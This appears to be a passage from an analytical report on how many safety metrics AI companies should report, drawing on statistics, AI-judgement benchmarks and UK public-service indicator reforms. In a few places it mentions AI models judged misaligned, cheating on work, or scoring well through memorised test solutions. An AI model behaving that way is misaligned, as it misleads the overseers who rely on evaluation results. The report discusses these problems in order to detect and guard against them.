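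Either correction makes real dangers much easier to miss. Suppose the new model is more dangerous in one way, and the effect is three standard errors in size. (A standard error is the typical size of the random error in a test result.) At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the alarm sounds when a result is more than 1.64 standard errors above normal, and the test detects the danger 91% of the time. At 0.1%, the threshold rises to 3.09 standard errors, slightly more than the effect itself, so the test detects the danger only 46% of the time.

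Statisticians often prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. This can preserve many more detections. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an analysis of 63 tests in which between 84.1% and 90.5% of results were positive before correction. A strict correction lowered that range to 65.1% to 84.1%, while controlling the false discovery rate left it unchanged. But most of those tests were already positive. If only one in 50 suspected dangers is real, the usual method for controlling the false discovery rate is nearly as strict as Bonferroni, so it would do little for a company looking for a single serious problem.

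A better option is to require two independent signals of the same danger. The company runs all 50 tests at 5% and follows up each positive result with a different test for that danger. It alerts decision-makers only if both tests are positive.

| Rule for each of the 50 dangers | Chance of at least one false alarm | Chance of detecting the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| One test at 5% | 92% | 91% |
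| One test at 0.1% | 5% | 46% |
| A test at 5%, then a second at 5% | 12% | 83% |
| A test at 5%, then a second at 2% | 5% | 76% |

These figures assume an effect of three standard errors on both tests. The last rule has the same overall false-alarm rate as the strict one but detects the danger 76% of the time instead of 46%. It also requires only three or four follow-up tests in a typical round. In 1979, Holmstrom suggested a similar way to save money by paying for a second signal only when the first result is bad. Similarly, in OpenAI's framework, a result above an indicative threshold leads to a deep dive.

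The two signals must concern the same danger. If the company acted whenever any two of the 50 tests were positive, regardless of which dangers they measured, it would still have a false alarm 72% of the time. The tests must also be able to fail independently. If the model has memorised the solutions to some exercises, running those exercises again will repeat the error.

How many false alarms a company should accept depends on how bad they are compared with missing a real danger. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a new model has a danger of this size. Compared with testing at 0.1%, testing at 5% produces about 2.45 more false alarms per round and raises the chance that the danger exists and is caught by about 4.5 percentage points (a tenth of the difference between 91% and 46%). The looser rule is then better if missing a danger is more than about 55 times as bad as a false alarm.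 A break-in to a hospital's systems is easily that much worse than a false alarm that takes two days of extra work. The looser rule is harder to defend if every false alarm delays a release by a month.

### Readers with limited time

Even without false alarms, a long list can hide the result that matters. Suppose a reader receives 200 results in no particular order and has time to examine 20. If one of the 200 should change the decision, the reader has a 10% chance of seeing it.

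Shortening the list doesn't help unless someone has an idea of what to remove. If staff discard 160 results at random, the important one stays on the list 20% of the time, and the reader then finds it half the time, so the overall chance of finding it is still 10%. But staff don't need to choose very well. If they pick the 20 results themselves, the reader is better off as long as their selection has more than a 10% chance of including the important one.

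Ranking helps much more. Suppose staff give each result a rough score for importance, and the one that matters tends to score three standard errors above the rest. It will be among the top 20 about 96% of the time. Even if it tends to score only one standard error higher, the reader will see it about 39% of the time. But if someone deliberately puts it last, the reader will never see it.

A rule that requires two signals is most useful to the busiest readers. Suppose staff use tests with the same error rates as before and pass on only the results that set off an alarm. If one signal is enough, the reader receives about ten irrelevant results and, usually, the important one. A reader with time for 20 results can examine them all and finds the important one 91% of the time, while a board with time for only two finds it 18% of the time. If staff require two independent signals, the first reader's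 chance falls to 83%, but the board's rises to about 81% because irrelevant results rarely set off both alarms.

Someone who wants a reader to decide well may have good reason to withhold information. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) prove that telling the reader everything is always best only if there is a single issue to consider. With several issues, leaving some information out can help by directing the reader's attention to the rest. Their paper *Optimal Attention Management* (2020) gives the example of a teacher who wants a student to do well in an exam. If the student finds it moderately hard to concentrate, the teacher gets the best results by leaving some information out.

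An AI company may not be well-meaning. *Attention manipulation and information overload* (Persson, 2018) models a firm that must disclose an unfavourable fact about its product to a customer with limited attention. If sending information takes little effort, the firm buries the fact among irrelevant ones, and the customer decides as if the firm had disclosed nothing. Persson cites an analysis of checking accounts at the ten largest US banks, in which the median disclosure statement was 111 pages long and no bank put the key information about fees on one page. Requiring clear language may not be enough, because the firm can also split one large cost into many small ones that each seem unimportant.

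But the firm behaves this way only if the customer would buy the product by default. If the customer needs a good reason to buy, the firm has an incentive to keep things simple. The same could be true of AI regulation. If a company can release a model unless a regulator objects, it may benefit from a long and confusing report. If it needs approval first, it has more reason to make the report clear, although it might still try to hide a result that would lead to a refusal.

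### When each side is right

The case for more metrics is strongest when the data are easy to collect and no reward depends on them, as with a simple log of what a model does during training. It is also strong when a company or an AI system already neglects whatever nobody measures, because a new metric then can't draw much effort away from unmeasured work. In both cases the new metric must add information, which it won't do if its errors have the same cause as those of the existing metrics.

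The case against adding a metric is strongest when the metric becomes a target for people who also do important work that is hard to measure. Even a perfectly accurate metric can do harm in that situation. An extra metric is also more likely to do harm if a single result can trigger a burdensome response, or if a reader who is already short of time receives it without a ranking of which metrics matter most.

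It is often easier for a company to change these conditions than to improve the metric. If the invented company wants to add a 51st test, it can keep the score out of staff bonuses, require a second test before anyone stops a release, and tell the board only if both are positive. Under those rules, the test is probably worth having even if it is fairly noisy. If the company instead makes the score a target and puts it at the end of a 200-page report, a more accurate test could easily do more harm.

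## Experiments on people and AI models that must judge from many measures

Even a reader with plenty of time can misjudge a long report by overlooking some measures, giving the same measure different weights in different cases, or favouring measures that support an opinion they already hold. These errors need different remedies, and more reading time mainly helps readers overlook fewer measures.

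Some of the most detailed recent evidence comes from experiments in which AI safety researchers judged research proposals and AI models tried to match their choices. Research proposals differ from safety reports, but judging either means combining several considerations into an overall opinion, with no known correct answer to check it against.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to judge 135 proposals. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all of them, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers read each set of three. They scored the idea, the method and the proposal as a whole from 1 to 5, and said how confident they were.

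They first worked alone, with 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each. They then spent an hour in pairs discussing their disagreements and revising their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. This was sensible, since two people who have just talked may agree only because one persuaded the other.

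The researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards, about what would be expected by chance. Agreement rose only for judgements made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and these made up less than a fifth of the comparisons. Discussion therefore seems to have helped more to show which judgements were reliable than to improve the average judgement. The 68% comes from just 65 comparisons, so chance alone could have moved it by 11 percentage points either way.

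The proposals may have been unusually hard to tell apart, because the model had drafted about 80 for each question and several rounds of selection had removed the weaker ones. When a strongly confident researcher scored two proposals at least two points apart, agreement rose to 83% for proposals on the same question and 79% for proposals on different ones. The researchers recognised large differences in quality fairly reliably but had much more trouble with small ones.

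If reviewers of AI models are similar, most of them will reach the same verdict on a model that is far from a threshold, but the verdict on a model close to the threshold may depend on who reviews it. A regulator could check this by giving the same report to two reviewers who don't confer, which would cost more than a single review but much less than another set of tests.

### What more time would fix

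Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used AI to sort the disagreements by cause. They did not test the effect of giving the researchers more time, so the last column below is only an estimate.

| Cause of disagreement | Share | Would more time help? |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Yes |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Yes |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Partly |
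| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | Partly |
| They had different expectations about what would work | 23% | Only with new evidence |
| They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% | Probably not |
| Other reasons | 19% | Unclear |

About a quarter of the disagreements arose because someone had missed something in the proposal or in earlier research. An expert with several weeks would probably catch most of these oversights. But 44% came from different expectations or different weights, and two experts could still disagree about those after studying a report for a month.

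Expert reviewers may also have less time than it seems. The human-written proposals on which the model based its questions were about 700 words long. If the model's own proposals were similar in length, the researchers spent about ten minutes on two pages, including the discussion. At that pace, a 319-page system card would take more than 26 hours, which is feasible for a reviewer with weeks to spare but not for a board member with an afternoon.

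Skipping results that look as expected saves time, and Mowshowitz (2026) tries to do this in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It works less well for a danger that grows slowly, because each new result looks much like the previous one.

Disagreement is harder to resolve when reviewers weight the measures differently than when they are short of time, because neither reviewer has necessarily made a mistake. One researcher may prefer an important project that will probably fail, and another a modest one that will probably work. An organisation can settle this by deciding on the weights before anyone sees the proposals. If it leaves the weights to each reviewer, the outcome will depend partly on who gets which report.

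### When two accurate measures point in different directions

It is harder to detect when people choose measures that suit an opinion they already hold. The temptation to do this grows with the length of the list, as Behn observed of managers under review. The 23% of disagreements that came from different expectations aren't evidence that people did this, since a researcher who has seen a technique fail several times is right to doubt the technique.

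*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) illustrates how much the choice of measure can matter. In this benchmark, an AI model works on one of eight open problems in AI research. It designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model uses the result to design the next one. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. The best of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, although the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

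Sherburn also measured how fast the leading models were improving. Measured by the computing power they need to match an expert's score, their ability has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But measured by the quality of their final results, their performance still doubles every 14.6 months. If these rates continued for a year, the first measure would rise 16-fold and the second by about 80%.

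Both figures are accurate. The first is more useful for estimating how much research a company can do with a fixed number of chips, and the second for estimating how good that research will be. Someone who already believes that AI progress is accelerating could quote only the first, and a sceptic could quote only the second. Sherburn reports both, which makes this kind of selection easier to spot.

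Sometimes a reader has good reason to dismiss a measure. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra "seems pretty misaligned", but the research firm SemiAnalysis gave the model 37.6% for alignment on the GDPx benchmark, four times the previous best score. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz takes the score as a sign that alignment metrics are poor.

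That may well be right, since a model can be careful with medical records and still cheat on other work. But a reader who already trusted Astra could just as easily quote the 37.6% and dismiss Mowshowitz's impression. An outsider who sees only the conclusion can't tell whether the reader had a good reason for ignoring a measure or disliked the result. It would help to ask reviewers to write down, before they see any results, which measures would change their minds and by how much.

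### AI as the reader

An AI model can read a long system card in full, so perhaps a board could give it the card and ask what matters. TASTE is a useful first test of this idea because its proposals are short enough for any current model to read two in full. If a model chooses poorly between them, lack of reading time can't be the reason.

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had scored the two at least two points apart, with strong confidence and after discussion. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time.

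The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who are sometimes wrong themselves, so the 77% should be compared with a maximum below 100%. Suppose two researchers each pick the better proposal 87% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They would agree with each other about 77% of the time, and even a perfect judge would agree with either of them only 87% of the time.

Fable 5's 60% may also be partly due to luck. A model that guessed would score that high only about 3% of the time, but Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the chance of at least one reaching 60% would have been about 44%. A company that runs many safety tests at once faces the same problem.

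There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess. With more reasoning effort, its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored each proposal separately. However, both versions used the same 92 pairs, so the second result adds less support than it seems to.

Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on TASTE. On TasteVal, however, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts. Mowshowitz says Astra now has the highest TasteVal score, but adds that leaked material may have helped it and that the writer Gwern has found serious problems with the benchmark.

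If both benchmarks are roughly right, leading models are better at designing experiments than at predicting which proposals experts will prefer. One likely explanation is that in TasteVal the model gets the result of each experiment and can correct a bad idea, whereas in TASTE it has to choose before anyone has tried either proposal. People who read safety reports usually lack such feedback too, so if they dismiss a result that was really a warning, nothing in the report will reveal the mistake.

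*rTaste* (2026) offers similar evidence. AI agents read a recent research paper and proposed five cheap follow-up experiments. Four larger models did this fairly well, but all the agents were worse at judging their own proposals than at writing them. The study found no evidence that an agent's preferred experiment was better than the first one it wrote.

### How the models went wrong

The models judged the same proposals inconsistently when their order changed. When Baig and colleagues swapped the two proposals in a pair, a model's estimate of the chance that one was better could change by as much as 25 percentage points. Models that were more sensitive to the order also tended to score lower overall. Baig and colleagues averaged the results from both orders to reduce the effect, and someone who uses AI to compare safety results could do the same.

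The models also focused too much on the question each proposal was supposed to answer, although they were given the researchers' instructions, which said not to. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on that question, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions.

This habit seems to have greatly lowered Fable 5's accuracy. It chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, or about 51 pairs. Its overall score was 60%, or about 55 of 92 pairs. If the two figures come from the same set-up, it was right about only four of the remaining 18 pairs, well below the nine expected from guessing. A result that far below chance suggests the model was consistently applying the wrong standard. Models did 17 percentage points better on these pairs when they could not see the question.

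A company could have the same problem if it asks an AI model whether a report shows that a new system is safe to release. The model might focus on results that answer the question directly and overlook a strange result in a chapter on something else. Asking it to list anything unexpected might work better, though nobody tested that here.

Baig and colleagues also tested the models with a simple request alone and with the researchers' scoring guide, examples of the researchers' past judgements, or both added to it. The guide raised Fable 5 from 46% to 60% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 40% to 55%. It made less difference to the other three models, but none did worse with it.

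Examples were less reliable. When Baig and colleagues added them to the guide, the Chinese model Kimi K3's score rose from 59% to 66%, the highest in the comparison, while Claude Opus 5's fell from 51% to 41%. These differences could be chance, since the margin of error for each model is about 10 points. But the models' explanations suggest that examples might do harm because models often picked up shortcuts from them, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked, instead of learning what makes a proposal good.

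This is the study's closest test of whether more information improves judgement. A short statement of what matters seems to have helped more than a longer record of past decisions. Neither is the same as adding another safety metric, so the result applies only loosely to safety reports.

### Whether the comparison was fair

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed their judgements. The author accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The author had left out this qualification because two people needed less than an hour each per label, and because a capable reasoning model should be able to use its time better than by imitating a conversation.

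Comparing Fable 5's 60% with the 53% agreement among researchers before they talked doesn't show that the model beats a person working alone, because the 53% includes many close calls that Baig and colleagues removed from the benchmark. Nobody knows how well the researchers would have done on the 92 clearer pairs without a discussion.

Another reader estimated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, and thought that Fable 5 had used very little reasoning and had no web search. In this reader's view, neither the researchers nor the model had enough resources to form a considered opinion. This seems like the more serious objection, because 9% of the researchers' disagreements arose from ignorance of earlier work, which a search might have fixed for either a person or a model.

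Several copies of a model could also debate each other. *rTaste* gives a little reason to doubt that this would help, since teams of agents did not on average propose measurably better experiments than a single agent using the same model. But that result is about proposing experiments, and debate might still help with choosing between them.

The study's small size limits all of these conclusions. The 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs, so one unusual proposal can affect several results. The ten researchers came from two organisations and may not represent the field. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, and a single study this small gives little reason to rule that out.

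### Summarising a report and judging its importance

A summary is good if it matches the report, which anyone with enough time can check. Judging importance also requires knowledge that may not be in the report, such as what decision the reader has to make, how bad each possible mistake would be, and what result would change the decision.

The invented company's model solved 39 of 50 security exercises. The company's report might spend ten pages on the exercises and mention in a single line that solutions to ten of them were already online. A one-page summary could give the 78% score, describe the exercises well and leave out that line without saying anything false. But without those ten exercises the score is 72.5%, so if the company had set its threshold at 75%, excluding them would have reversed the result.

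The scores on TASTE give a rough idea of how much this could matter to a busy reader. In the earlier case of a board that can examine only 20 of 200 results, a random selection has a 10% chance of including the one that matters. If the selection were made by an AI model that can tell the important result from an ordinary one 60% of the time, and its errors followed a bell curve, the chance would be about 18%. With a judge who was right 77% of the time, it would be about 41%.

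These figures may be too pessimistic, because an alarming safety result could stand out more than a good research proposal. But they show why boards should be careful about letting a model decide which results they see. Even at 60%, the model does better than random selection, but the board would still miss the result it needed four times out of five.

It is safer to give AI narrower questions whose answers people can check. It could list every test whose solutions might have been online, find every figure that changed since the last report, or flag each threshold for which the company reports no result. People would still have to decide which questions to ask, and they could miss a danger nobody had thought of.

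A company can test whether a model is ready for more than this. It could take 50 old reports, insert into each a problem that experts agree should stop a release, and ask the model to list the 20 most important results in each. It could then give human reviewers a day to read each of the same reports. If the model found the problem in 45 reports and the reviewers found it in 30, the board would have good reason to let the model choose what board members read first.

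## Field studies of public services that added or cut indicators

In 2006, central government in England used an estimated 1,200 indicators to monitor local councils, which run services such as rubbish collection, housing and care for the elderly. Five years later it had abolished the whole system. Changes like this show how people behave when a metric affects their budget or job, which experiments on reviewers can't. But governments rarely set up these changes as experiments, so it is often hard to tell what the metrics caused.

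### England's councils: from 1,200 indicators to none

The Labour government promised in a 2006 White Paper, or statement of planned policy, to replace the 1,200 indicators with about 200. The final list had 198 and took effect in 2008. Each area also negotiated targets with ministers and could earn a reward payment for meeting them. By 2010 there were about 4,700 of these local targets, or about 31 for each of the roughly 150 areas.

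Councils had to report much more than the 198 indicators. Pickles admitted in *Local government accountability*, a written statement to Parliament of October 2010, that the real number of reporting requirements was "far higher". The Local Government Association, which represents councils, had tried to count them. According to its *Data burden and the single data list*, an average single-tier council, which runs all the services in its area, had to report 43,000 different pieces of information. Some of these needed an entry for every pupil or every household on benefits, which brought the total to more than 12 million entries.

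The 2006 reform therefore seems to have shortened the list ministers looked at much more than it reduced councils' work. An AI company could repeat the mistake by cutting the metrics it shows its board from 100 to 10. The board would have less to review, but the staff would save no time if regulators and outside graders still wanted the other 90.

Cost was central to the case for abolition made by the coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, which took office in May 2010 with Eric Pickles as local government minister. In June the government said in *Pickles strips away pointless town hall red tape targets* that councils in Leicestershire had 90 full-time staff collecting more than 3,000 data items for central government, at £3.7 million a year, or roughly £1,200 per item. The area also went through 83 inspections a year, which cost another £3.6 million in staff time.

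Ministers published these figures while arguing for abolition. According to the notes at the end of the announcement, the 90 staff worked for the police, fire, probation and local health services as well as the councils. The announcement also gives two figures for the cost of reporting to central government, £1.8 million in the main text and £2.6 million in the notes. The higher figure comes from a study of four councils. The burden may still have been real, but ministers had chosen a striking case and gave no estimate of the data's value.

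Pickles stopped the inspectors' area assessments in June. In October he let the areas choose whether to keep or drop the 4,700 targets, and cancelled the reward payments. He said in *Councils' red tape cut as 4,700 Whitehall targets slashed* (2010) that he was doing this because national targets made councils work on what mattered to central government, not because "measurement and targets are always a bad thing".

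In April 2011, a single list of all the data the government wanted from councils replaced the national indicators. The change dropped 56 datasets and greatly shortened another 19. A new rule also said that councils need not supply data outside the list unless the government pays extra for it. A committee that includes the Local Government Association (LGA) oversees changes to the list. The rule may have been more useful than the cuts, because it made officials justify new requests, which councils previously had to meet.

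### What happened after abolition

Pickles expected councils to publish their data online, where "an army of armchair auditors" would check that services met local needs. Several councils later ran into serious trouble, and Northamptonshire in 2018 and Birmingham in 2023 gave formal notice that they could not balance their budgets. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that financial insecurity still hampers many councils. Regular audits of accounts also fell badly behind. A December 2026 item on LocalGov's *Transparency* page reports that only 1% of local bodies had published signed-off accounts for 2022/23 on time, and that a new Local Audit Office will oversee the system.

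Central monitoring has also returned on a smaller scale. *Local government outcomes framework call for feedback* records that the government launched a draft with 15 outcomes in July 2025. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) issued the first edition in February 2026. By Kent County Council's count, MHCLG's *Local Outcomes Framework* (2026) has 16 priority outcomes, each with its own metrics. MHCLG told a parliamentary committee that the data would help it judge whether councils were meeting their legal duty to provide good value, and that this could lead the government to intervene. Metrics can be hard to choose even for a short list of outcomes. In July 2026, the ministry was still looking for a metric for what councils were doing about climate change, according to a written answer published by UK Parliament (2026).

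Nobody can show that councils failed because central government stopped monitoring them. The government dropped the indicators just as money became scarce. In June 2010 it promised not to reduce that year's general grant, but by October Pickles was telling Parliament that local government had to "take its share of the cuts". The government also decided that summer to abolish the Audit Commission, which had overseen the auditing of councils' accounts. Any of these changes could have contributed to a council's failure eight or thirteen years later.

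Pickles also abolished the indicators everywhere in England at once, so no English council kept the old system for comparison. If he had dropped them first in a randomly chosen half of the areas and three years later in the rest, researchers could have compared the two halves. An AI regulator could stagger cuts to its reporting requirements in a similar way, but it would learn much less because there are only a dozen or so large developers.

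Even with the old indicators, ministers might have missed the worst failures. A council can meet every target for its libraries and rubbish collection while borrowing far more than it can repay. Audited accounts would be more likely to reveal the debt than another 50 measures of its services.

### More targets and worse services

The Welsh evidence against large numbers of targets is more direct. Boyne and Gould-Williams (2003), in *Planning and performance in public organizations*, collected data on five features of planning in 70 local government services in Wales, including the number of precise targets, whether the service had a formal improvement plan, and what staff thought of planning. Performance tended to be worse in services with more targets and better in those whose staff liked planning.

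A link between more targets and worse performance could mean that targets do harm, perhaps because managers with 30 of them can't concentrate on any. But poor performance could also lead to more targets. Suppose a council leaves its good library service with five targets and gives its failing housing service 30 as part of a rescue plan. Housing will then have more targets and worse performance, even if the plan is working. A third factor could also cause both. An anxious manager, for example, might set too many targets and run the service badly.

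Researchers could help answer this question by following the same services over several years. If performance usually fell after a service gained targets, the targets would be a plausible cause, but if it had usually fallen beforehand, they would look more like a response to the decline.

In *Performance Targets and Public Service Improvement*, Boyne and Chen (2006) used data of this kind on 147 English education authorities from 1998 to 2003 and found that pupils' exam results improved more where the authority had a target for them. This is compatible with the Welsh result, because an authority could gain from its first target for exam results and still lose from its thirtieth target overall. Boyne and Chen also judged success by exam results, so their study does not show whether teachers neglected something else to improve them.

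Reviews of the wider research mostly find that measurement improves performance. *The Impact of Performance Management on Performance in Public Organizations* (Gerrish, 2016) combined 2,188 estimates from 49 studies and found that the average performance management system, which typically includes measures, targets and rewards or penalties, had a small positive effect. The effect was much larger in high-quality studies of systems that followed good management practice. *Performance Management and Public Service Improvement* (Andrews, 2014), a review for a Welsh government commission, reached a similar conclusion and listed the 2003 study among a few exceptions. It found much less evidence that performance management saves money.

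These reviews share some of the 2003 study's weaknesses. Andrews warns that most of the research compares organisations at a single point in time, so it can't establish the direction of causation either. A well-run council may be good at both measuring its work and doing it. Anyone who rejects the 2003 result because it is only a correlation should be nearly as cautious about many of the positive results.

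A bigger difficulty is that the reviews mainly compare stronger performance management with weaker or none. They give good reason to think that an organisation should measure its work, but they don't show whether a council with 198 indicators should add another. The negative finding about the number of targets is more relevant to that question, even though it comes from one small study. Boyne and Gould-Williams also found that, on balance, planning seemed to help performance slightly, which suggests that setting fewer targets might be better than abandoning planning.

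### When Wales stopped publishing league tables

Wales also provides some of the best evidence that removing a published metric can do harm. From 1992 to 2001, the government published the exam results of every secondary school in England and Wales, and newspapers turned them into league tables. In July 2001 the new Welsh government stopped publishing the results, but England continued. The exams, the national curriculum and school inspections stayed much the same in both countries.

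*A natural experiment in school accountability* (Burgess, Wilson and Worth, 2010) compared Wales, which dropped the tables, with England. The later council reforms had no such comparison. The study measured how results changed in each country between pupils who took their exams before Wales's decision and pupils who chose their subjects after it. For example, if the share of pupils with at least five good passes at age 16 had risen by 8 percentage points in England and 4.6 in Wales, the 3.4-point difference would be the effect of dropping the tables, assuming Wales would otherwise have kept pace with England.

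The 3.4-point fall is the study's estimate, but the two figures used to illustrate it are invented. In a year group of 150, it means about five fewer pupils got the five passes they needed for further study. Results also fell by 1.92 grades per pupil, or about one grade in each of two subjects. Burgess and colleagues compare this to the harm from making classes about 30% larger, using optimistic estimates of how much class size matters.

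The newspapers ranked schools by the share of pupils with five good passes, so schools had a reason to concentrate on pupils near that borderline. But average grades fell by about as much as that share did, which suggests that the tables had done more than encourage schools to get a few more pupils to five passes. Both measures come from exams, so neither would show whether Welsh teachers used their new freedom to encourage curiosity, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example.

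Other Welsh policies could explain part of the fall. Burgess and colleagues looked for other policy changes and found few, apart from some to less important tests for younger children. They also used primary schools as a comparison, because the league table decision didn't affect those schools. With only two countries, though, they can't completely rule out an unrelated Welsh problem that began at about the same time.

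Wales no longer had a prominent comparison that parents and officials could use to put pressure on weak schools, but it kept collecting the data. Schools still knew their results, inspectors still visited, and by 2010 anyone could look up an individual school on the Welsh government's website. The top quarter of schools showed no effect, perhaps because they had never been under much pressure. For AI, this supports publishing a few comparable figures that people will act on. It gives much less support for adding results to a system card if outsiders can't compare them with another company's.

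Schools could still publish their own results, and Burgess and colleagues checked how many did. In Cardiff, 12 of 17 secondary schools reported the main figure on their websites or in their annual reports, and the five that didn't had results well below the local average. In Plymouth, England, only six of 16 schools reported their results, and all six were above average. A reader who relied on what schools chose to publish would have thought both cities' schools were better than they were. The same could happen if AI companies decide for themselves which safety results to release.

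### The gaming of NHS targets

From 2001, the government gave each National Health Service (NHS) organisation in England an annual star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets. A few "key targets" counted for much more than the rest. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, call this system "targets and terror" because managers who did badly risked public shaming or dismissal.

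Reported performance improved. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. By March 2003 almost no patient in England had been waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment. The share of patients on the waiting list who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

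The ambulance service is especially informative because its target hardly changed. From 1996, ambulances were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some ambulance organisations managed only 40%. The government made this a key target for star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst was close to 70%. Since the service had already had the metric for years, the improvement seems to have come from the penalty for missing the target.

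Some of the improvement was false. Bevan and Hood graph ambulance response times. The number of responses should fall smoothly as the minutes pass, but in some places it spiked at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had recorded slightly slower responses as on time. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance organisations had "corrected" their times in this way. Other organisations found different ways to meet their targets.

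| Target | What some organisations did |
|---|---|
| Reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes | Recorded slower responses as being within eight minutes |
| Deal with emergency patients within four hours | Kept patients waiting in ambulances outside the hospital |
| Find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours | Put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds |
| Shorten the wait for a first eye appointment | Cancelled or delayed follow-up appointments |

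The hospital that delayed follow-up eye appointments may have met its target with accurate data, but at least 25 of its patients lost their vision over two years because of the delays. No target covered follow-up appointments, so the hospital gave them lower priority, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict.

Nobody knows how common gaming was. In the studies Bevan and Hood cite, the share of organisations involved ranged from 7% to 33%. The lower figure comes from spot checks in 2002, when auditors found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three of 41 organisations and reporting errors of some kind at 19. The government never checked the data systematically, even though much of it came from the organisations being rated.

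Patient surveys offer a rough check on the emergency department figures. In 2004–05, officials reported that hospitals dealt with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said this had happened to them. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, however, so at least some of the improvement was probably real. Bevan and Hood conclude that they can't tell how much of the gain was genuine.

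This case is a reason for caution about very short lists of safety metrics. The NHS had about 50 kinds of targets, but managers gamed the ones that threatened their jobs. Cutting the list to the key targets would have left the same incentives in place. A measure of delayed follow-up appointments would have exposed the problem at the eye clinic, even if it had not counted toward anyone's rating.

Bevan and Hood quote an earlier description of most indicators as "tin openers rather than dials", meaning that they show that something needs investigating but don't give a reliable reading. The danger comes from attaching penalties to these indicators as if they were reliable. For example, a high hospital death rate may mean poor care or sicker patients, and some surgeons reportedly became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients when their own rates were published.

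Even the combined rating could mislead. Researchers found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care. A hospital could also have the maximum three stars despite scandalously poor treatment in one department. The Mid Staffordshire hospital failure later made this danger notorious.

Regulators could look for a spike just on the safe side of a threshold in AI companies' results too. It would be much harder to find, since an ambulance service answers thousands of calls a year and a company releases only a few major models. A spike would be easier to find in data on frequent events, such as how quickly companies respond to safety incidents. For individual models, rerunning a sample of the tests would be more useful.

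### Why lists grow back

Åge Johnsen, a researcher in public management, argues in *What Does 25 Years of Experience Tell Us* that growing lists of indicators, the strategic use of performance figures and indicators that lose their value are probably unavoidable results of a system that works. In a democracy, different groups want to know different things and use indicators to challenge the people in charge. Johnsen suggests that indicators may be as important in political competition as prices are in markets.

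Indicators stop distinguishing good performers from bad ones for several reasons, some of them good. ANZSOG's *The public sector performance paradox* (2021), a public management school's summary of work by Sandra van Thiel and Frans Leeuw, explains that this happens when everyone improves, when the worst performers leave, or when people learn to manipulate the figure. A manager who still wants to tell good work from bad then has to find another measure, and if nobody retires the old one, the list of indicators gets longer.

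AI evaluations become less informative as models improve, so much of the growth in system cards may be justified. Van Thiel and Leeuw also warn that having fewer indicators makes it harder to get an accurate picture of performance, which is another reason not to treat every addition as a failure.

But Johnsen's argument is hard to test. If growth is a sign of health, then 198 indicators, 1,200 indicators and 43,000 pieces of information could all be healthy. It would help to know how many new indicators replaced worn-out ones and how many were added alongside them. Even if growth is normal, someone still has to do the extra work. Johnsen is most persuasive about what reformers should expect. A large cut, like the one after 2006, is unlikely to last unless someone is also responsible for regularly removing measures. Pickles at least recognised this when he planned to review the single data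 list every year.

### What 162 metrics cost one hospital

The cost of reporting is easier to establish than its effect on performance. *The Volume and Cost of Quality Metric Reporting* (2023) counted 162 measures of adult inpatient care that Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore reported to outside bodies in 2018. The researchers interviewed the staff involved, estimated how long each step took, and multiplied the time by the cost of employing them. Their estimate excluded any work to improve care.

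The total was 108,478 hours, or about 54 people working 2,000 hours a year. Staff cost about $5.0 million and outside suppliers another $0.6 million. On average, each metric took 670 hours a year.

The average hides very large differences between types of metric:

| Source of the data | Number of metrics | Staff cost per metric per year |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | 96 | $37,554 |
| Patient charts, read by staff | 26 | $33,871 |
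| Electronic records | 4 | $1,902 |
| Other sources | 36 | about $15,100 |

The last figure is the total minus the other three groups, and isn't in the study itself. The researchers were surprised that metrics based on insurance claims cost the most. A hospital already has to prepare claims to be paid, so one might expect those metrics to cost almost nothing extra. An AI company could make the same mistake by assuming that a safety metric would be cheap because its computers already recorded the data.

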